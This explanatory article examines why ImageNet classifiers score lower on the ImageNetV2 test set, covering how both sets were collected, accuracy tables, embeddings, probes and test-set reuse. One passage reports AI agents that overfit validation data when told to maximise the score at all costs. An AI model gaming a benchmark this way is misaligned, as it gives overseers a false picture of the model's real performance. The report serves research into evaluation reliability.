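# Why ImageNet classifiers lose accuracy on newly collected test images while some of their representations hold up

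## ImageNet, its second test set and the parts of a classifier

ImageNet is a database of about 14 million photographs sorted under nearly 22,000 nouns. Most computer-vision research uses a smaller set of images from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a competition that began in 2010. Since 2012 this set has had the same 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, and has been split into about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of the classes. Its accuracy is the share of photographs for which it chooses the labelled class. The organisers never published the labels of the test images, so for more than a decade most papers have reported accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 images per class.

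In 2019 a group at Berkeley published a second ImageNet test set, following the original collection process as closely as they could. Every classifier they tried did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The networks behind these classifiers also produce other outputs, such as numerical descriptions of an image and rankings of several labels, and some of these appear to degrade much less. Whether they do, and why accuracy falls, depends partly on how people made the two sets and partly on what accuracy measures.

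### How the validation set came about

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) is the official account of how the dataset was built. The organisers took the classes from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. They picked 1,000 groups, none of which sits above another in the hierarchy, and sent each group's synonyms to image search engines. Since an engine returns only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, they also added words from the parent class ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The training images came from several engines, while the validation images came almost entirely from the photo-hosting site Flickr. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that the validation images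 were collected up to three years after the training images.

Search results contain many irrelevant pictures, so the organisers next had people vote on the candidate images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, saw a batch of images with the definition of one class and ticked those that contained an object of that class, however cluttered the scene. An image was included if a "convincing majority" ticked it. The number of votes required varied by class, so five voters might have to agree on a Burmese cat but far fewer on a cat. To set the threshold for a class, the organisers had at least ten workers vote on a first sample of its images and used the results to estimate how reliable a given tally was.

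The search query therefore determined the proposed label before anybody voted, as *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) stresses. The workers only confirmed or rejected that label. They were not asked what else the picture showed, or whether a neighbouring class would fit better. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). Their example of what can result is a photograph with the single label "computer mouse" that also shows a keyboard, a space bar, a desk, a mobile phone, a window shade, a T-shirt and a sweatshirt, all of which are ImageNet classes.

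### The replication

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) replicated the validation set rather than the training set. The validation set has one main source, its labels are public, and researchers had been tuning their models on it for years. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, ten per class.

They searched Flickr with the same WordNet synonyms, at first for photographs from 11 July 2012 to 11 July 2013, the year after the release of the 2012 competition data. They didn't reuse the original period because the best pictures from those years might already be in ImageNet, and near-copies of its images could have slipped into the new set. The drawback of a later period was possible drift in what people photograph. For classes that ran short, they extended the period to July 2014 and widened the queries, much as the original team had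 done. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order may rely on models trained on ImageNet and, if so, would have favoured photographs that such models recognise. The search produced 208,145 candidates.

The voting task was also close to the original. Workers saw a grid of 48 images and a class definition with a link to Wikipedia, and their instructions were nearly the same. At least ten workers judged each image. Each grid included at least six images from the old validation set, three of the class in question and three of a similar class, so the same workers judged old and new images side by side. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it for its class.

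At this point an exact copy became impossible. The ImageNet team had not published its thresholds for each class, and the workers of 2010 to 2012 were no longer there to ask. Recht and colleagues instead tried to match the outcome of the vote. For each class they sorted the old images into five bins by selection frequency (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on), then drew ten new images in the same proportions. The average selection frequency came to 0.73 for the new set and 0.71 for the old one. (They also built two versions from images with more votes; "ImageNetV2" without qualification means the matched one.)

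Finally, they removed near-duplicates and reviewed every image themselves, replacing bad ones over 33 rounds. When they later ran a standard network on the successive drafts, its accuracy rose by about 4 points, so this hand-picking doesn't explain the drop.

### The accuracy gap

Two common measures of a classifier are top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose label matches the highest-scoring class, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among the five highest-scoring classes. The competition came to rely on top-5 accuracy because a photograph labeled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program has no way to tell which one the label names.

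Recht and colleagues ran 67 models, from pre-neural methods to the best networks of 2018. A few of their results, in percent, with the accuracy gap (old accuracy minus new) in points:

| Network | Top-1, old set | Top-1, ImageNetV2 | Gap | Top-5, old set | Top-5, ImageNetV2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large (best on the old set) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 96.2 | 90.1 | 6.1 |
| NASNet-A Large (smallest top-1 gap) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 5.6 |
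| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 12.8 | 92.9 | 84.7 | 8.2 |
| MobileNet v1 (largest top-1 gap) | 71.0 | 57.4 | 13.6 | 90.0 | 79.4 | 10.6 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 11.7 |

"Smallest" and "largest" here refer to the 64 convolutional networks, the type of neural network that then dominated the field. The three older methods lose 6 to 11 points, but they start from accuracies of only 21% to 35%. The best model drops from 83% to 72% in top-1 accuracy and from 96% to 90% in top-5. The top-5 drop is equivalent to about five years of progress, since the winners of the 2013 and 2014 competitions had already reached 89% and 93% on the competition's own test images.

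The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new test set. The former leader fell to third, AlexNet stayed 64th, and no model moved more than five places in top-1 accuracy. The relationship between accuracy on the old set and accuracy on the new one is nearly linear. Whatever causes the gap affects very different networks to a similar degree, and the old set remained a good guide for choosing between two models.

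Newer models have a smaller but still clear gap. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 88.4% accuracy on the old set and 81.4% on ImageNetV2 for a classifier built on a large network trained on images without labels. The gap is 7.5 points for SigLIP 2 and 7.7 for PEcore, which both learned from images paired with text. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports average accuracies of 79% on the old set and 72% on the new one for 36 models with large-scale pretraining.

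### Encoder, embedding, head

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes the usual way to divide a classifier's computation. The last layer produces the answer, and all the earlier layers make up the encoder, a function h that turns a photograph x into a list of p numbers, h(x). This list is called the photograph's embedding or representation. The largest DINOv3 network has embeddings of 4,096 numbers.

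The last layer is the classification head. For each class c it holds a list of p weights, w_c, and a single number b_c, the bias, and it computes a score:

z_c = w_c · h(x) + b_c

The dot means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. With 1,000 classes there are 1,000 scores, and the top-1 answer is the class with the largest score. Anything else computed from the network is a derived output. Examples are the five highest-scoring classes, the ranking of all 1,000, the confidence (the scores rescaled to probabilities that sum to one), the similarity between two embeddings, and the photographs whose embeddings lie nearest to h(x). The first three depend on the head, while the last two use only the embeddings.

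Let y be the label on file. The margin is the score of the labelled class minus the best score among the others:

m = z_y − (largest z_c among all c other than y)

The top-1 answer is correct when m is positive. Top-1 accuracy is therefore the share of images with a positive margin, and it discards everything else about m: an image at −0.01 and an image at −10 each count as one error. Writing r for the strongest rival class and putting in the formula for the scores gives

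m = (w_y − w_r) · h(x) + (b_y − b_r)

So when comparing two classes, only an embedding's position along the direction w_y − w_r affects the difference between their scores. A short move along that direction can change which class scores higher, while even a long move at right angles to it leaves the difference unchanged.

Russakovsky and colleagues explain the top-5 rule with a photograph of a strawberry and an apple. Suppose a toy network classifies this photograph using three classes (strawberry, apple, container ship) and embeddings of two numbers, the first responding roughly to strawberries and the second to apples. All biases are zero, and the weights are (1, 0) for strawberry, (0, 1) for apple and (−1, −1) for ship. If the photograph's embedding is (2.0, 2.2), the scores are 2.0, 2.2 and −4.2. The label is "strawberry" but the top-1 answer is "apple", so the margin is −0.2 and the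 image counts as an error.

This embedding is still quite informative. It clearly represents both fruits, strawberry ranks a close second, and a search for similar embeddings would find fruit rather than ships. A second photograph of the same plate, taken from a slightly different angle, has embedding (2.2, 2.1). The two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means they point in the same direction, so for most purposes they are the same. But the second photograph has a margin of +0.1 and counts as correct.

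The answer could also have been correct with the first photograph. If the search query had been "apple", the photograph would have had the label "apple" and a margin of +0.2. If training had left the head with a bias of 0.3 for strawberry, the same embedding with its original label would have had a margin of +0.1. But if the encoder had barely detected the strawberry and produced an embedding of (0.1, 2.9), the margin would have been −2.8, and the fault would lie in the embedding. Top-1 accuracy counts this failure and the first photograph's narrow miss as one error each.

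### What could lower the score

Top-1 accuracy thus depends on the image, the label, the embedding and the head together, and a drop of 11 points could come from any of them. It could also come from the old score having been too high in the first place. The candidates are these:

- Chance: 10,000 photographs are only a sample, and an unlucky draw could hold more difficult ones than usual.
- Test-set reuse: researchers spent years choosing designs and settings by their score on the same 50,000 images, which may have inflated that score.
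- Harder images: the new photographs may be correctly labelled and still somewhat harder for the networks than the old ones, because small choices in collecting and cleaning changed the mix.
- Biased selection: ten votes measure selection frequency only roughly, so the matching may have let in images with less real support than their old counterparts, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, estimate that correcting for this leaves 3.6 of 11.7 points unexplained.
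- Wrong or incomplete labels: Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of the old labels incorrect and find several classes in a third of the images, so a sensible answer can count as an error, and this may happen more often in the new set.
- The geometry of the embedding: a small shift along the directions that separate similar classes could turn many margins negative while the embeddings stay nearly as similar to one another as before.
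- The classification head: its weights fit the training images and may suit the new embeddings badly, even where a different head on the same encoder would do better.

These candidate explanations overlap. A photograph that few workers picked is more likely to have a doubtful label, and its embedding may well lie close to the boundary between two classes, so a single misclassified image can count toward three of them. Adding up the estimated contribution of each explanation can therefore count the same part of the gap more than once.

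## Which outputs lose accuracy on the new images and which hold up

The accuracy gap is undisputed. The claim that embeddings hold up is much less secure, because many of the usual embedding scores come from entirely different images, and some come from tests so easy that the scores could hardly have dropped. A fair test freezes the encoder's weights and computes the same score from its embeddings on both the ImageNet validation set and ImageNetV2. Researchers have done this with strong 2025 encoders for linear probes and zero-shot classification, and both scores are lower on ImageNetV2. For most other outputs, the ImageNetV2 score is hard to find or missing.

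### Linear probes and zero-shot classification

A linear probe is a new classification head trained on a frozen encoder's embeddings, here using the labelled ImageNet training images. Its accuracy measures how well the scores w_c · h(x) + b_c separate the classes, where h(x) is the embedding of image x.

Zero-shot classification replaces the weights w_c with the embeddings of 1,000 phrases, one for each class, such as "a photo of a strawberry". These embeddings are not fitted to ImageNet's training photographs. They come from a text encoder trained together with the image encoder so that a photograph and its caption get similar embeddings. The classifier assigns each photograph to the class whose phrase embedding is most similar to the photograph's.

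The probe results in this table come from *DINOv3* and the zero-shot results from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Accuracies are top-1 and in percent, and gaps are in percentage points. A dash means *Perception Encoder* has no zero-shot score for that encoder.

| Encoder | Probe, old set | Probe, ImageNetV2 | Gap | Zero-shot, old set | Zero-shot, ImageNetV2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
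| PEcore G | 89.3 | 81.6 | 7.7 | 85.4 | 80.2 | 5.2 |
| SigLIP 2 g | 89.1 | 81.6 | 7.5 | 85.0 | 79.8 | 5.2 |
| EVA-CLIP 18B | 87.9 | 79.3 | 8.6 | 83.8 | 77.9 | 5.9 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 7.0 | – | – | – |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 7.8 | – | – | – |
| AIMv2 | 87.9 | 79.5 | 8.4 | – | – | – |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 7.8 | – | – | – |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 77.1 | 8.8 | – | – | – |
| Franca | 84.8 | 75.3 | 9.5 | – | – | – |

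Every probe loses between 7.0 and 9.5 points of accuracy, compared with the 12.8 points ResNet-50 lost in the original replication. But the newer encoders also start with fewer errors, and relative to that starting point they do slightly worse than ResNet-50. ResNet-50's error rate rose from 23.9% to 36.7%, a factor of 1.54. DINOv3's rose from 11.6% to 18.6%, a factor of 1.60, and the factors for the other eight probes range from 1.61 to 1.72.

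A better yardstick is the trend among older models. The probit scale replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale the accuracies on the two test sets lie almost exactly on a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted it to 50 ImageNet-trained networks:

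probit(new accuracy) = 0.946 × probit(old accuracy) − 0.309

The line gives 79.4% on ImageNetV2 for an old accuracy of 88.4%. DINOv3 reaches 81.4%, two points higher. The other eight probes also lie above the line, by roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points. Higher accuracy alone would therefore explain most of the shrinkage in the gap, and the rest looks like a modest real gain.

The zero-shot scores drop less, by only 5.2 to 5.9 points, even though these models start from lower accuracy than the probes and models with lower accuracy usually lose more. For PEcore, the line predicts 75.4% on ImageNetV2, but the model scores 80.2%. Earlier zero-shot models also held up better. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for CLIP, the 2021 OpenAI model that made zero-shot classification popular. The larger version of CLIP drops from 75.5% to 69.0%, about half the loss of ResNet-50,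 which has nearly the same accuracy on the old set. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also places two CLIP models above the trend for ordinary networks.

PEcore gives the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of head because both of its scores come from one encoder at one image resolution. Replacing the phrases with a trained probe adds 3.9 points on the old set but only 1.4 on the new one. The gains are 4.1 and 1.8 points for SigLIP 2, and 4.1 and 1.4 for EVA-CLIP, though there the resolution also changes. In all three cases, more than half of the probe's advantage on the old set is lost on the new one. One plausible reason is that ImageNet's training and validation labels come from much the same process, so a probe can learn patterns from that process that help less on ImageNetV2.

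Both sets of figures have small biases. The DINOv3 team chose each probe's settings by its accuracy on the old set, which slightly inflates the old score. Bolya and colleagues tuned their training recipe using an average over six benchmarks, including ImageNetV2, so the new set was not a fully independent test of PEcore. However, SigLIP 2 has the same zero-shot gap, so this tuning probably explains little of it.

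### Encoders trained without labels

Perhaps the problem starts earlier, when an encoder learns from ImageNet's labels. Self-supervised methods instead train the encoder on images alone, for instance by pushing two altered copies of a photograph towards the same embedding. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) compared twelve such methods in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, using the ResNet-50 architecture and the weights released by each method's inventors. Many of the releases had no classification head, so the team trained a linear one for each encoder on the labelled training set, following the procedure in the method's paper. They then tested all twelve on the validation set and five variants of ImageNet: the validation set with revised labels, ImageNetV2, artistic renditions, sketches, and photographs that other researchers had picked because networks misclassify them.

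The twelve self-supervised models lose 13.0 to 14.7 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. DINO, an ancestor of DINOv3 and the most accurate of the twelve on the old set, drops from 75.1% to 61.4%. SeLa, the least accurate, drops from 66.5% to 53.4%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained with labels throughout loses slightly less, so self-supervised training did not reduce the loss here. DINO's 61.4% is also slightly below the 63.0% predicted by the trend line for ordinary networks.

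The correlation between accuracy on the old set and on ImageNetV2 is 0.99 across the twelve methods. For renditions, sketches and the hard photographs it is only about 0.6, and DINO falls from first place to seventh on renditions. Ozbulak and colleagues cite some changes of rank on ImageNetV2, such as Barlow Twins going from fourth to seventh, as a warning against reading much into small improvements. But four of the methods score between 59.6% and 59.8% there, a range of 20 photographs out of 10,000, so those changes of rank mean very little. The loss of around 13 points shared by all twelve training methods is more informative.

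The study can't determine whether the embeddings cause the loss of accuracy, because labels still affect the results. The encoders were trained without labels, but the heads were trained with them, and accuracy is measured against them.

### Neighbours and retrieval

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier comes closer to testing the embedding on its own, because it has no head to train. It finds the k labelled reference images whose embeddings are most similar to that of a photograph and assigns the most common class among them. On the old set, k-NN scores are only a little lower than those of probes. Bolya and colleagues report 86.8% for PEcore with k-NN, against 89.5% with their own linear probe. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.6% for SigLIP 2 with nine neighbours and the whole training set as reference.

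Neither paper reports k-NN accuracy on ImageNetV2. *DINOv2* (2023) reports it only for the old set and tests the new one only with linear probes. Anyone who has run those probes could measure it with little extra work, since they already have the test embeddings. Until someone does, the k-NN gap could be anywhere from close to zero to larger than a probe's, so k-NN is no evidence that embeddings hold up.

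In image retrieval, a system ranks a gallery of images by their similarity to a query, and its score depends on how high the correct images rank. The standard galleries come from datasets other than ImageNet. *Battle of the Backbones* (2023), a large comparison of pretrained networks, uses landmarks in Oxford and Paris, bird species, wild plants and animals, and objects from the ObjectNet test set. *DINOv3* uses landmarks, museum artworks and street views of Amsterdam.

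Retrieval results on such galleries don't reliably predict accuracy on ImageNetV2. The DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 probes are within 0.2 points of each other on ImageNetV2, but on the hard version of the Oxford landmarks, DINOv3 has a mean average precision (a score from 0 to 100 for how high the correct images rank) of 60.7 and SigLIP 2 has 25.1. Finding another picture of the same building evidently depends on properties of an embedding that have little to do with ImageNet accuracy, so an encoder could do very well at retrieval and still have a large accuracy gap.

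A classification set can also be used to test retrieval, by counting a result as correct when it has the same label as the query. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) shows that this test can badly understate how much class information an embedding contains. On photographs of cats and dogs, which are easy to tell apart, image-to-image retrieval scores 87.1 for CLIP, 84.3 for DINOv3 and 81.8 for DINOv2. With 16 labelled examples per class, the same embeddings give classification accuracies of 99.7%, 97.8% and 97.3%. Retrieval scores lower because cosine similarity reflects everything two pictures have in common, so a cat on a sofa may reasonably be closer to a dog on a sofa than to a cat in a garden. A drop in class retrieval on ImageNetV2 could therefore reflect a different mix of backgrounds, with no loss of class information.

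### Scores with and without class labels

Probes, zero-shot classification, k-NN and class retrieval use an embedding in different ways, but all of them treat ImageNet's label as correct, so a wrong label lowers their accuracy however good the embedding is. If an encoder places each of 100 old and 100 new photographs among images of the right kind, but 10 of the old labels and 15 of the new ones are wrong, k-NN scores 90% on the old photographs and 85% on the new ones, a 5-point gap caused entirely by the labels.

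The labels are much worse in some classes. In the class "polecat", only 32% of the old images have a correct label, according to Volkov and colleagues. When they tried different zero-shot phrases with SigLIP 2, one that described an origami polecat scored 84% on this class and the next best scored 52%, although the class contains no origami. With labels like these, a high score isn't a sign of good recognition. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that the accuracy gap narrows across 315 networks when any valid label counts as correct.

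A label-free measure avoids the problem. The clearest result of this kind on ImageNetV2 concerns agreement, the share of photographs for which two networks give the same top-1 class, right or wrong. Baek and colleagues computed it for pairs of their 50 networks and again found a straight line on the probit scale:

probit(new agreement) = 0.972 × probit(old agreement) − 0.274

The line relating how often two networks agree on the old photographs to how often they agree on the new ones is nearly the same as the line for accuracy, and the difference between the two slopes is not statistically significant. Two networks that agree on 80% of the old photographs will agree on about 71% of the new ones, while a network with 80% accuracy on the old photographs drops to about 69% on the new ones.

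Mistakes in the label file can't cause this drop in agreement, because agreement is calculated without the labels. The photographs themselves must differ in some way. Ambiguous labelling could still be part of the explanation, since two networks can give different but equally sensible answers to a picture of several objects. A test set with more such pictures will have lower agreement as well as lower accuracy. The result also doesn't show that the embeddings got worse. Agreement compares top-1 answers, which also depend on the head and can change when an embedding changes very slightly.

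One could test the embeddings directly by comparing the similarities between photographs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) does this on the ImageNet validation set. One of its measures, representational similarity analysis (RSA), takes the distances between all pairs of photographs in each of two models and computes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. For DINOv2 and DINOv3, the correlation is about 0.82. Nobody seems to have published such a figure for ImageNetV2, and there is no basis for assuming that it would be the same. Even if it were, both encoders might have deteriorated in the same way, since RSA compares them only with each other and not with an outside standard of correctness.

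Brain recordings could provide an independent standard for judging embeddings. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) describes models that predict the DINOv2 embedding of a picture from the brain activity of a person looking at it, then find the picture with the closest embedding in a gallery of 50 or 100. When the models pick the wrong picture, it usually belongs to a category similar to that of the correct one. The images came from earlier brain-recording experiments. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this with ImageNetV2, or used ImageNetV2 to test how well embeddings predict people's judgements of similarity.

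### Could an unchanged score have registered a loss?

If a score stayed level between the original and new test images, whether that meant anything would depend on how far the score could have moved.

Top-5 accuracy seems to degrade less than top-1 accuracy on the new images because it starts so close to 100%. PNASNet, the most accurate model on the old test set in the original replication, lost fewer points of top-5 accuracy than of top-1. Yet its top-5 error rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, a factor of 2.6, while its top-1 error rate rose by a factor of 1.6. Its top-5 accuracy also fell further on the probit scale, by 0.49 compared with 0.36 for top-1.

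The same proportional increase in errors lowers accuracy much less when accuracy starts near 100%. With 16 examples per class, CLIP misclassifies 0.3% of the cat and dog photographs. If new photographs raised that error rate by the same factor as DINOv3's on ImageNetV2, about 1.6, it would become 0.48%, or about five errors in 1,000 images instead of three.

The cat and dog task is also coarse, so mistaking one breed of dog for another doesn't count as an error. If a network loses 7 points of top-1 accuracy and nine in ten of the additional errors are between classes in the same broad group, its accuracy on the broad groups falls by only 0.7 points. The embedding may have lost much of the detail that separates one terrier from another, but accuracy on the coarse task would barely change.

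Measures of similarity can be coarse in the same way. Another measure that Koepke and colleagues use, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the main directions in which two sets of embeddings vary. In their analysis of image and language models, three directions carry 80% of its weight. Pairs of one image model and one language model reach 83% to 92% of the level that pairs of image encoders reach on CKA, but only 51% to 58% on RSA, which depends on the full ordering of distances. So a CKA value that stayed level on ImageNetV2 would not show whether the finer arrangement of the embeddings had changed.

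The size of the two test sets, 50 images per class against 10, also matters whenever a test set serves as its own gallery. Volkov and colleagues measured the effect for k-NN with SigLIP 2, always classifying the same validation photographs but varying the number of reference images:

| Reference images per class | Best k-NN accuracy, old set |
|---|---|
| 10 | 73.4% |
| 20 | 77.5% |
| 50 | 80.9% |
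| 100 | 82.6% |
| whole training set | 86.6% |

Reducing the number of images per class from 50 to 10 lowers k-NN accuracy by 7.5 points, as much as the SigLIP 2 probe's whole accuracy gap. Running k-NN within each test set would therefore show a large drop even if the new photographs were no harder. Class size also affects retrieval scores. If the score is the share of the first ten results that have the query's label, it can't exceed 90% on ImageNetV2, where each photograph has only nine others in its class.

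Another family of scores is biased in the opposite direction. Mutual k-NN alignment is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over items. Koepke and colleagues found that, with k = 10, the alignment between an image encoder and a language model falls from 0.135 in a gallery of 1,024 items to 0.008 in a gallery of 15 million. In a sparse gallery, the two models often have the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. As the gallery grows, closer matches become available for each model, and these differ between the models.

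The same decline appears on ImageNet itself when the gallery grows from 1 to 49 validation images per class. RSA and CKA stayed stable, as did a version of the neighbour score in which k is always 1% of the gallery. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two image encoders, were also far more stable, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the largest galleries. A comparison of the two test sets with a fixed k would still favour ImageNetV2, because its gallery is a fifth of the size, and that could hide a real loss. Repeatedly drawing ten images per class from the old set would make the galleries equal in size. For k-NN, it is simpler to use the ImageNet training images as the reference for both sets.

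A loss of accuracy can also go undetected because there are too few test images. Experiments on similarity or human judgement often use a few hundred pictures or fewer, since each one requires money or scanner time. At 80% accuracy on 500 images, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points, so the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either way, too wide to detect a 3-point loss. When two separate samples of 500 are compared, both are uncertain, and the interval for the difference is about 5 points either way. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77% requires about 2,900 images from each set. The full test sets are large enough, with an interval of about 0.9 points either way.

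"No significant drop" is a much weaker finding than equality. To support equality, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, say 2 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that. Suppose accuracy is 80% on the old images and 79% on the new. With 500 images from each set, the interval runs from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 6. The drop is not significant, but the data are also compatible with a loss almost as large as DINOv3's. With the full test sets, the interval runs from a loss of 0.1 points to a loss of 1.9. This drop is statistically significant, but the data support the claim that the score holds up to within 2 points, because the whole interval lies below that limit.

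## Sampling error, test-set reuse and harder images

Even a perfect replication of the ImageNet validation set would have produced slightly different scores, simply because it contains different photographs. Recht and colleagues separate this kind of luck from two other sources of the accuracy gap. Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be the much larger populations of labelled photographs from which the two collection procedures drew. Writing A for a classifier's accuracy,

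A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

(Their version uses error rates, which only reverses the signs.) The three brackets have names:

- The adaptivity gap, A(S) − A(D), is the amount by which the old score overstates accuracy on the population behind it, because researchers adapted their classifiers to those particular 50,000 images.
- The distribution gap, A(D) − A(D′), is the effect of drawing from a slightly different population.
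- The generalization gap, A(D′) − A(S′), is pure sampling error, since nobody had seen the new images when they built the classifiers.

The equation is true by definition, but only the total on the left is measurable, so attributing the loss to any one of the bracketed terms requires further evidence.

### Sampling error

With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a measured accuracy is largest when the accuracy is 50%, where it is 0.5 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore extends at most about 1 point either way. Even a 99.99% interval extends at most 2 points, so sampling error can't explain gaps of 10 points or more.

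The number of images rules out chance as the explanation for the accuracy drop. The number of classifiers adds little to this argument, because all 67 were tested on the same 10,000 photographs and an unlucky draw would have lowered all their scores together. If the new procedure systematically favoured harder photographs, that effect would be part of the distribution gap.

### Test-set reuse

Test-set reuse could explain both why accuracy falls on new images and why some representations hold up. Suppose someone trains 30 versions of a network, all with a true accuracy of 76%, and keeps the one with the best top-1 score on the validation set. If their errors were independent, the chosen version's score would overstate its true accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points on average, purely by chance. This procedure doesn't select for lucky results on measures based on nearest neighbours or similarities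 between embeddings. On new images, top-1 accuracy would therefore fall back while those measures stayed the same.

Tuning models on the test set is common. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) point out that the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a programming library, scores the network on the validation set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. The published code for several well-known networks even labels the validation set "test".

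If this had inflated scores more and more over the years, later classifiers would have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. In the extreme case, progress on ImageNetV2 would have stopped. Instead the classifiers kept almost the same order, and for the convolutional networks Recht and colleagues found, in percent,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 1.19 for the slope. Each additional point on the old set came with slightly more than a point on the new one.

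They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, and found accuracy losses of 3 to 15 percentage points. One network dropped from 93.6% to 85.3%. Searching over three important settings for those that worked best on the new images raised its accuracy only to 85.8%, which suggests that the drop did not come mainly from having settings tuned to the old test images.

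This evidence does not rule out that test-set reuse inflated every classifier's score by the same amount, say 5 points, because a uniform increase would change neither the ranking nor the slope. Recht and colleagues concede this, and note that a clean test would need images from the original collection that someone had kept hidden for years.

Held-out training images are the nearest substitute for an unused test set from ImageNet's original collection. In one experiment, researchers set aside 250,000 training images in five groups of 50,000. For each group, they trained a ResNet-50 on the remaining training images plus the validation set, then tested it on the group they had left out. Top-5 accuracy was between 92.55% and 92.62% on the five groups, 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. So ResNet-50 did not do visibly better on the validation images, which researchers had used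 for tuning, than on other images from the original collection. The training images come from more search engines and may be slightly easier, which could hide a small boost to validation accuracy from tuning. But to hide a boost of several percentage points, they would have to be easier by almost exactly that amount.

### Later tests of reuse

Fregonara and colleagues directly measured how much choosing a model on the test images inflates its score. For each of eight CIFAR-10 networks, they trained 30 versions with random settings. They then compared the version that did best on separate validation images with the version that did best on the test images. They repeated this procedure 30 times with fresh splits of the data. Choosing on the test images raised the average test score by 0.08 to 0.18 points. On four tasks with far fewer examples, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points.

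Within each task the gain was nearly uniform, and the ranking hardly changed. Such constant inflation can't be detected from ranks and slopes, but on CIFAR-10 it is tiny compared with the roughly 7 to 9 points that similar networks lost on the rebuilt test set. The main limitation is that a random search over 30 settings is a much weaker form of reuse than a decade of research in which each team builds on earlier teams' scores.

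In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight datasets over many rounds of trial and error. For ImageNet, 25,000 images provided the feedback and another 25,000 served as a holdout that the agents never used. In one experiment, the agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten their previous best. Across the datasets, they did at least as well with this single bit of feedback as with full scores.

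The agent gets so little information about the test images this way that the inflation can be bounded. With 50 attempts, seven improvements and 5,000 test images, it is at most 4.7 points at 95% confidence. This limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so it is about 2.1 points for 25,000. The agents did overfit when they had direct access to the validation data and instructions to maximise the score at all costs. In that setting, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

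Another reason why ordinary reuse does so little harm on ImageNet is theoretical, and involves the large number of classes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) studies an attacker who submits k classifiers and sees only their accuracy on n test images. With two classes, the attacker can inflate accuracy by an amount of order √(k/n). With m classes, the inflation is at most of order √(k log(n)/(mn)) or k/n, whichever is larger. For 1,000 submissions and 50,000 images, this gives about 14 percentage points with two classes and 2 with 1,000 classes, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors.

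Another reason is that networks make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that comparing many classifiers on the same test set leads to overfitting much more slowly when the classifiers are similar.

A third proposed safeguard is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that, on benchmarks that combine several tasks, a deliberate attacker can produce misleading winners even when the leaderboard reveals only new records. Safe reuse therefore isn't guaranteed, although such attacks are weak evidence about researchers who aren't trying to cheat.

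### Skill and difficulty

Sampling error is ruled out and test-set reuse apparently has little effect, so the distribution gap must cause most of the accuracy loss. Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how harder images could lower so many scores in such a regular way, though they stress that it isn't meant as the true explanation.

Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty and 84% when skill is higher by 1. Within a test set, difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

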